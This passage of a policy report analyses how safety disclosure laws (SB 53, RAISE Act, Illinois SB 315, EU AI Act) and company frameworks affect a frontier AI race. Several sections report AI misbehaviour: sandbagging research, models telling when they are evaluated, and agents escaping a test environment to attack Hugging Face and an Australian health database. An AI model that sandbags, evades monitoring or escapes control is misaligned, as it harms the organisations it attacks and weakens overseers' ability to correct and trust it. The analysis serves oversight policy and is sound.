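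OpenAI says that before using the exception, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the clause, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

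Suppose Alder has such a rule and Birch releases a model that could help people make biological weapons. Before Alder can relax its safeguards, it must establish that Birch's are weaker, not just that Birch has the capability. Alder can then reduce its safeguards to just above Birch's level. Birch can't use the same rule to go lower, because Alder's safeguards are still stronger. Two companies that follow the rule honestly therefore can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The least careful company without such a rule sets the lower limit.

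The clause is hard to apply honestly, since each company decides for itself what counts as "comparable". It dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's policies have been changing. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the original 2023 framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

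Anthropic's policy has changed from a promise about its own conduct to one that depends partly on what other companies do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Even then, it reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

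Like the February 2026 version, the July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic still plans to maintain its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But it writes of the more demanding industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has made commitments aimed at staying in line with them only "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Anthropic also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

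The two companies' rules respond differently to the same news.

| What Alder knows about Birch | Alder has a rule like OpenAI's | Alder has a rule like Anthropic's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birch released a dangerous model with weak safeguards | Alder may relax its safeguards, within limits | Alder's conditional commitments do not apply |
| Birch released a dangerous model, but its safeguards are unknown | Alder must keep its safeguards | Alder's conditional commitments do not apply |
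| Birch meets the recommended industry standard | Alder must keep its safeguards | The commitments apply if other relevant developers also meet the standard |

So when Birch says nothing about its safeguards, a rule like OpenAI's keeps Alder's safeguards in place, while under a rule like Anthropic's, Alder's extra commitments don't take effect. A trustworthy report that Birch is being careful would help under the Anthropic-style rule. Under the OpenAI-style rule, a report that Birch is careless could do harm, because it would give Alder the confirmation it needs before relaxing its safeguards. Whether disclosing safety practices calms a race therefore depends on what the report reveals and what rivals have promised to do in response.

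The timing of a report also matters under a rule like OpenAI's, because a release triggers the rule. A report that Birch is using a dangerous model internally could make Alder hurry, but Alder could not cite the rule as permission to weaken its safeguards.

Anthropic explains the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone may leave the least careful developers to set the pace and may lose its own ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but in Gan's model one lab's restraint still reduces the risk somewhat. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up an unconditional commitment because of what it expected rivals to do. American planners similarly used the missile estimates, which forecast what the Soviets could build, to justify orders years before anyone could count the missiles.

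### When knowledge led to restraint

Better information slowed the American missile programme somewhat. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 Minuteman missiles beyond those already on order, and McNamara proposed 100. He based this on an analysis of Soviet and American forces, which convinced the other advisers that the country did not need more. They also worried that a larger force might provoke a Soviet build-up, and suggested that the government publicly emphasise its slower pace. Gordon's *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* records a later cut, from 1,300 planned Minuteman missiles to 1,200.

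The Soviet Union still expanded its force. In a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian, US intelligence expected it to have 205 to 235 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1964. Kaplan notes that historians disagree about whether the American build-up caused this or the Soviets would have built the missiles anyway. McNamara slowed the growth of a force that was already far ahead, which is easier than giving up a lead.

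In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its most advanced models to meet standards for alignment, security and monitoring. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that the pause came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained access to real organisations during tests. The companies therefore had evidence of a shared danger, the condition under which Fudenberg and Koh's models predict restraint.

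But OpenAI was responding at least partly to its own accident, and it might have paused regardless of what its rivals had disclosed. A clearer case would be a company that slowed down after learning only of a rival's incident, or that ended a pause early after learning that its rivals had not slowed down. Outsiders could recognise either case only if they knew when each pause began and ended, what work it covered, and what the company knew about its rivals at the time.

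## What the laws require: triggers, detail, timing and recipients

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans, summarise their risk assessments and report serious accidents. Some of this information goes to officials in confidence. None of the laws requires a developer to announce that it has paused a training run or to say how fast its research is moving.

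### Three states, one template

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

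Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The basic report covers only the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

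"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

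New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's governor signed the final version of its law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and makes large developers register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can add reporting duties by regulation. Registration has opened, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team.

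The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third law built on the same template. The law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must register from January 2027, but they do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028.

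### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, keep technical documents ready for the Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

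Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, including its evaluation results and the company's reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The report is generally due by the time the model goes on the market, and updates are normally due at least every six months for a company's most capable models. Signatories need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

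The table compares the state laws with the EU Act as adopted in 2024 and the Code as published in 2025.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Compute trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations |
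| Revenue test for the fuller duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Safety framework | Published; reviewed yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California | Sent to the AI Office (Code) |
| At release | Public report; large developers add risk summaries | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Detailed report to the AI Office (Code) |
| Internal use | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to another schedule | No separate periodic report |
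| Serious incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | Same as New York | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days depending on the harm (Code) |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Other filings | None | Registration every two years | Yearly registration; yearly independent audit | Notice within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold |
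| Who reads the reports | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; Department of Financial Services | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general; auditor | AI Office; public where summaries are needed |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | Sensitive material in public summaries; very little in reports to the AI Office |
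| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is much larger. If Alder had annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. The states' main penalties also apply only to large developers. A company with a 10²⁶ model and revenue of $400 million must publish the basic release report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it does neither.

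The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not need a report if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. The EU Code is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

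### Why the triggers count computing power

Legislators want to cover models that can do dangerous things, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has tested it. Training compute is easier to use as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts and, with similar methods, more compute usually produces a more capable model.

If Alder has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second. A run on all of them reaches the European threshold after about three days and 10²⁶ operations after about 29. Alder's lawyers can therefore tell before the run starts which rules will apply.

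California wrote this preference for predictability into the law. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders cannot see a training run and have to estimate its size.

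Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and it can become a less accurate one. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The state laws count compute used for the original training and for later modifications such as reinforcement learning, but they do not mention compute a finished model uses to produce an answer. Giving a model longer to think can therefore make it more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold. The laws also do not mention the compute that went into a larger model whose outputs a developer used to train a smaller one. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, where it warned that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks too.

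The revenue test, which spares small firms the cost of the fuller duties, creates a different kind of gap. A well-funded company that kept its best models to itself and sold very little could stay below $500 million in revenue. It would then owe no framework and no summaries of internal-use risk, even if it were in a strong position in the race.

The 10²⁶ threshold is older than the state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers above it to tell the federal government about their training runs, model security and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information every quarter, covering both runs already under way and those companies planned to start within the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalised the proposal. Officials would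 have learned more about where each company was heading from this proposal than from any of the other rules, because planning a run would have been enough to trigger disclosure.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that uses capability itself as the trigger. Federal agencies run classified tests of how well a model can attack and defend computer systems, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If a model passes a secret threshold, its developer may give the government and selected partners access for up to 30 days before release. The order excludes models whose weights anyone can download. It is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

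A capability trigger would catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But nobody knows whether the rule applies until someone tests the model. If the threshold is secret, companies have trouble planning and outsiders can't judge how well the test works. The White House had completed its framework for testing AI models by August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

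### What crossing a threshold tells a rival

How much a company reveals just by starting to report depends on where the threshold is and whether anyone announces the crossing.

A fixed compute threshold reveals almost nothing about Alder or Birch. Both crossed 10²⁵ long ago, and everyone assumes their newest models are well above 10²⁶. Birch already knows that Alder is a frontier developer, so it learns nothing from Alder's name on New York's public list of registered companies.

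The list would reveal more about a newcomer. New York bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state until it has registered. If a company known for online shopping appeared on the list, its rivals could infer that it was training a large model, perhaps before it announced any product. They would learn this only once and would not learn how good the model was.

The EU goes further, because the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. A new entry identifies a particular model to rivals but gives them only a lower bound on its compute, which is a poor measure of an eight-week lead.

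Crossing a disclosure threshold reveals more about a company when the threshold is close to the frontier. California's annual review is meant to keep the state's definition of a frontier model up to date. If the state raised the threshold to a level that only one or two companies had reached, crossing it would show that another company had caught up with them. A regulator that wanted to avoid this could keep the threshold low enough to include every serious competitor and ask for more detail in private.

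Capability thresholds reveal the most to competitors, especially if officials act on them. Gao reports that in June 2026 the government had OpenAI limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and officials approved each user individually. Competitors could tell from this that the government regarded the models as unusually powerful, even without seeing the classified scores.

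### Release triggers and internal use

The state laws require their most detailed public reports when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Use by the company's own staff doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving the model to an assessor such as METR if the main purpose is evaluation. A company can therefore use a model for months to write code and design experiments before it has to publish this report.

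If Alder releases a model in July that it has used internally since January, an accurate report on it might even mislead Birch into thinking that it has caught up.

The release trigger has no exception for small releases, so on a plain reading a company that lets a dozen trusted customers use a model has deployed it and must publish the report. A report is also due for a "substantially modified" model, but developers have more discretion over updates because each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

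Several duties apply to internal use. A large developer's published framework must cover how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight there. Incident reports must include whether the incident involved internal use, but they go to the state in confidence.

The periodic summary is the duty that matters most for unreleased models. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. New York and Illinois have the same default, but a different schedule requires the state's agreement.

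If Alder starts using a new model the day after it files a quarterly summary, California may not hear about it for 13 weeks. Alder's lead is only eight weeks, so Birch could overtake it while the state's most recent information still showed Alder in front. With regular quarterly filing and new models starting at evenly spread times, officials would wait about six and a half weeks on average. That is much better than waiting for a release, but too slow for a warning about something that develops in days.

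The content requirements are a bigger limitation than the timing. None of the three laws requires the summary to state a model's test scores, the date it entered internal use or how many employees have access to it. The duty covers "any assessment" the company makes, so the depth required depends largely on what the company's own framework promises, and a compliant summary could run anywhere from two paragraphs to fifty pages.

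The summaries may also leave out what most affects the race. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research isn't a catastrophic risk under the state definition unless it could lead to one of the listed harms, such as a model escaping control. One company might reasonably discuss it as a catastrophic risk, while another could leave it out. Officials who read every summary could still be unable to tell which company was ahead, or by how much.

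The EU has a wider gap here. Its duties mainly concern models that developers place on the market. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude a model used purely for internal processes if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The two-week notice can come before release because it is triggered by compute, but a six-monthly update covers only models already on the market.

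### Who can pass the reports on

California and Illinois limit access to internal-use summaries to officials with a specific need to know, and New York limits it to authorised officials. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records laws. New York's exemption looks carelessly drafted, because it refers to summaries under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone requesting the records might try to argue from this mismatch that the exemption doesn't apply.

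The states differ on which reports officials may share and with whom. California's law lets officials send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not list internal-use summaries. Illinois expressly allows sharing only for incident reports. New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase the law does not restrict to New York or the United States.

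New York therefore offers the clearest route for a state filing about an unreleased model to reach federal officials. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing such reports securely between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Wider sharing would let more officials compare companies, but it would also create more places where reports could leak.

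Illinois gives auditors more access than it gives state officials. An auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, and the developer may make the same redactions even if officials ask for access.

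The fullest report an American developer is required to make goes to a foreign regulator, the EU's AI Office. Under the EU Code, the office receives evaluation results and risk reasoning with almost no redactions, while California receives summaries. The Code was written to regulate a market, but it may leave the EU with the most detailed account of an American model.

### Position, conduct or neither

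Legislators did not design these duties around race models. California's stated reasons include public trust, accountability and prompt warning of dangers, and its findings list competition among the things greater transparency can advance. The classification below is therefore our own analysis of the texts, and covers only what Birch could learn from each of Alder's filings.

| Duty | What Birch could learn | Reason |
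| --- | --- | --- |
| Published framework | Conduct | It contains Alder's promises about testing and safeguards |
| Notice of a changed framework | Conduct, sometimes position | It reveals a changed promise within 30 days; new precautions can hint at a new capability |
| Basic release report | Neither | The release itself has already shown Birch the model |
| Risk summaries at release | Position and some conduct | They describe dangerous capabilities and outside testing, but only after the deployment lag |
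| Internal-use summaries | Neither, unless they leak | If they leaked, they could reveal the position and conduct of unreleased models |
| Incident reports | Neither, unless they leak | A description of an accident can show what a model is able to do |
| State registration | Neither | It would reveal rough position only for a newcomer |
| Illinois audit report | Conduct | It covers whether Alder followed its framework |
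| EU compute notice | Rough position | The Commission may list the model |
| EU model report | Neither, unless it leaks | Published summaries could reveal some of both |

Nearly all the information about where developers currently stand goes to officials. The public gets information that is either old by the time it appears or about what developers promise to do. This design is fairly reassuring for anyone worried that disclosure could intensify a race. Each state also publishes a yearly account of incidents without company names, but there are so few frontier developers that it may be easy to tell which one had a distinctive accident.

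The laws do less to support pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back if each learns promptly when the other departs from an agreed path. The Illinois audit is the closest legal equivalent, since a trusted outsider checks whether Alder kept its word. But the audit happens only once a year, and Alder then has 30 days to publish the result. If Alder dropped its sixteen weeks of tests just after one audit, Birch might not find out for more than a year.

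The laws also don't require Alder to promise sixteen weeks. A framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, which don't include the length of testing or the speed of development. Companies could benefit from making vague promises, because these give an auditor little to check, while a specific promise can be checked properly. New York's requirement for a framework "in detail" may encourage companies to be more specific once its office starts to enforce it.

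Alder may also change its promise without permission. If it cuts its tests from sixteen weeks to six and publishes the new framework with a reason, it has complied. Birch would then learn of the change within 30 days, much sooner than from an audit. If both companies want to pace, this helps because each can quickly see when the other departs from its promise. If they do not, the notice could prompt Birch to cut its own tests.

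Foreign competitors can read public disclosures without necessarily having to make their own. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A foreign developer that stays out of the American and European markets can study Alder's framework and risk summaries without having to file anything.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is very short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers of control:

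1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
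4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first layer covers training, so it starts earlier than most of the legal duties. A company that followed it would know about a dangerous capability well before release, but under the Accord that knowledge goes to the company's board. In Mascellino's account, the Accord imposes no duty to report capabilities to the government, competitors or the public, and no limit on how fast a company may develop its models. Gan analysed the Accord and found that audits of this kind reduce the risk somewhat but leave the incentive to race in place.

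The audits concern conduct. They could reassure Birch only if Alder published the result, which the Accord does not require. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and might exchange information about conduct at those meetings, but it is unclear what they will tell each other.

The Accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and left the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

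The Illinois audit is narrower than the Accord's but has stronger enforcement. It tests whether the company complies with the state's disclosure rules and its own framework, whereas the Accord's auditor is meant to judge whether the safety controls work. The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and its payment cannot depend on the findings. The company must publish a version of the report and can be fined for failing to hire an auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from disclosure towards independent verification.

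### Does federal law override the states?

As of late November 2026, no federal statute had displaced the three state laws, though technology companies had been seeking one for some time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. This puts pressure on states, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The New York and Illinois laws both took their final form after the order.

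Two proposals in Congress could change these requirements. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from adding substantive duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three laws contain.

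On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, announced a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

The state laws already allow for federal rules on reporting incidents. California and New York may let a company follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule as compliance with its entire act, but only if the rule also required independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

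## Do developers report truthfully? Incentives and the compliance record

Under the state laws and the EU's AI Act, developers write nearly all the reports about themselves, and officials seldom see the underlying records. How much anyone can rely on a report therefore depends on what the developer stands to gain or lose by telling the truth.

### Looking weaker, looking stronger

Alder has several reasons to understate what its newest model can do. If extra safeguards are required at some level of capability, a score just under that level could save Alder months of work. A modest score also draws fewer questions from officials and hides Alder's lead from Birch.

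The developer also has reasons to overstate its capabilities. Investors, customers and recruits prefer a winner, and its rival Birch might stop competing if it thought it was hopelessly behind. But a bluff can backfire, as Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles did.

The recipient of the report changes both temptations.

| | Public report | Confidential report to the home government |
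| --- | --- | --- |
| Understating | Avoids safeguards and hides a lead, but disappoints investors and customers | Avoids safeguards, and nobody else is disappointed |
| Overstating | Attracts money and staff, and may discourage rivals | Gains little, unless the company wants government contracts or favours |

Confidentiality removes most of a developer's reasons to exaggerate a model's capabilities, but it also removes the main deterrent to understating them. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons show that adding a second listener can make a speaker more or less honest. Alder, for example, would hesitate to call its model unremarkable in a report that its investors could also read. Officials can partly restore this deterrent by comparing a confidential report with what the company tells customers and shareholders.

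### When lying pays

The basic condition comes from the economics of crime. Lying pays when

G > p × F,

where G is the gain from the lie, p is the chance that someone detects and punishes it, and F is the penalty.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it forbids large developers from misstating whether they are following their own frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

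A large developer has revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, or about eighteen hours of sales. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of sales.

Suppose Alder skips ten of its sixteen weeks of tests, reports that it did them all, and earns an extra $10 million for each week it saves. It would gain $100 million by lying.

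| Maximum penalty for one violation | Chance of detection needed to deter the lie |
| --- | --- |
| $1 million (California) | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $600 million (EU, at revenue of $20 billion) | 17% |

California could prove many violations, but even if detection were certain and each violation drew the maximum fine, it would need to prove a hundred just to cancel the gain.

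Besides the fine, Alder risks losing customers and being sued by people the model harms. If R is the cost of lost reputation and L the cost of lawsuits, lying is profitable when G > p × (F + R + L). Suppose R and L together come to $300 million. Under the Californian fine, a 33% chance of detection is now enough to deter Alder, and almost none of that deterrence comes from the fine.

Whistleblowers affect p. If 50 employees know about the missing tests and each has an independent 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Alder is then better off telling the truth. If fear of dismissal halves each employee's chance, the combined chance falls to 22% and Alder is better off lying. Real employees don't decide independently, because one dismissal can frighten all of them, so intimidation may reduce the chance even more than this calculation suggests.

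Confidential reporting weakens the reputational penalty for false reports. If officials catch a false report and keep the matter private, Alder's customers never hear of it. But officials can demand the records behind a claim, which newspaper readers cannot, so they may be more likely to detect a false report, even though being caught would harm Alder less.

### Misleading without a false sentence

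Alder may not need to lie. It can choose tests that give the answer it wants and then report the results accurately.

Developers can most easily understate a model's capabilities by putting little effort into testing it. Drawing out what a model can do, called "elicitation", involves giving it better prompts, tools, more attempts or a little extra training. Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) and found that most of them raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A report that a model failed a test is therefore hard to interpret unless it also describes how much effort the testers put into elicitation.

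A company can overstate a model's ability by running many tests and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that providers could withhold weaker scores. If 27 equally good variants differed only by luck, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the variant's true level on average. The site's operators disputed the study's conclusions, arguing that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. They had already criticised Meta for entering a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released.

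Alder can also choose when to test. It can test an early version in March, keep training until June, and attach the March results to the June release. Or it can finish the most worrying tests after release, so that it can truthfully write in its first report that they are under way.

Definitions matter as well. A company that reports every "serious" incident may have decided that an escape with no known victim is not serious.

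The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, because the company itself may be fooled. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that instructions could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general scores. A dishonest developer could give such instructions, but a model that can tell it is being tested could also underperform without them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by giving models a mixture of test transcripts and ordinary ones. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model needs this ability to change its behaviour during tests unprompted, but having it does not mean the model will do so.

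SB 53's ban on misleading statements could cover these practices when they are deliberate, but the good-faith exception makes them hard to punish. A prosecutor would have to show that the company knew its testing was weak or had no reasonable basis for relying on it.

### What companies publish

The broadest measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers collected public information on the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

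The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Over the year, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. The fall in the average somewhat exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies that had never taken part, some with very low scores.

Companies used to disclose much less about risks than about capabilities. In 2023 every company was opaque about risks and how it reduced them. By 2025 companies tended to publish evaluations of both capabilities and risks, and the larger gap was between publishing results and letting outsiders check them. Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often couldn't reproduce the evaluations, and that only some companies let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its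 training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

Training compute was one of the most opaque subjects in the index. AI21 Labs published its figure in 2024 but then stopped disclosing it. The legal duties depend on compute, so without these figures the public can do little to check whether a company near the threshold has crossed it.

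The index counts disclosures but doesn't test whether they are true, so a company could score very well by publishing a complete but dishonest account of its models. The index does give some idea of companies' incentives. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a good one.

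### The first complaints under SB 53

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which California requires. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model in four risk categories (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning each a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, in June, July and September. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, counts these as at least three violations.

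OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It published assessments of the same models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had just become public.

The case depends partly on whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them, and no court has ruled on it. If the Midas Project were right about all three alleged violations and the state imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. The dispute also supports the case for written frameworks, because an outsider could spot the possible breach by comparing two public documents. That would have been impossible if OpenAI had filed both in confidence or promised nothing specific.

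The law did less well with the largest incident of the year. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024 and sign this narrower one instead. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now also wants a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

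European law has a similar gap. The EU's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the attack, because OpenAI had not released it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so its enforcement record is short. Companies' reports to the AI Office are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they are.

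### What outsiders had not been told

The disclosures that followed the Hugging Face attack give an unusual view of how long bad news can stay inside a company.

| What happened | When | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring of tests | Months before the attack | September 29, from a newspaper |
| OpenAI saw models escaping the test environment and let the test continue | Late May | August 26, from OpenAI |
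| Agents attacked Hugging Face | July | July, from OpenAI |
| Agents entered an Australian government health database | By July 20 | September 23 |
| An agent in a test found a way to query a public chatbot | September 20 | September 25, from OpenAI |

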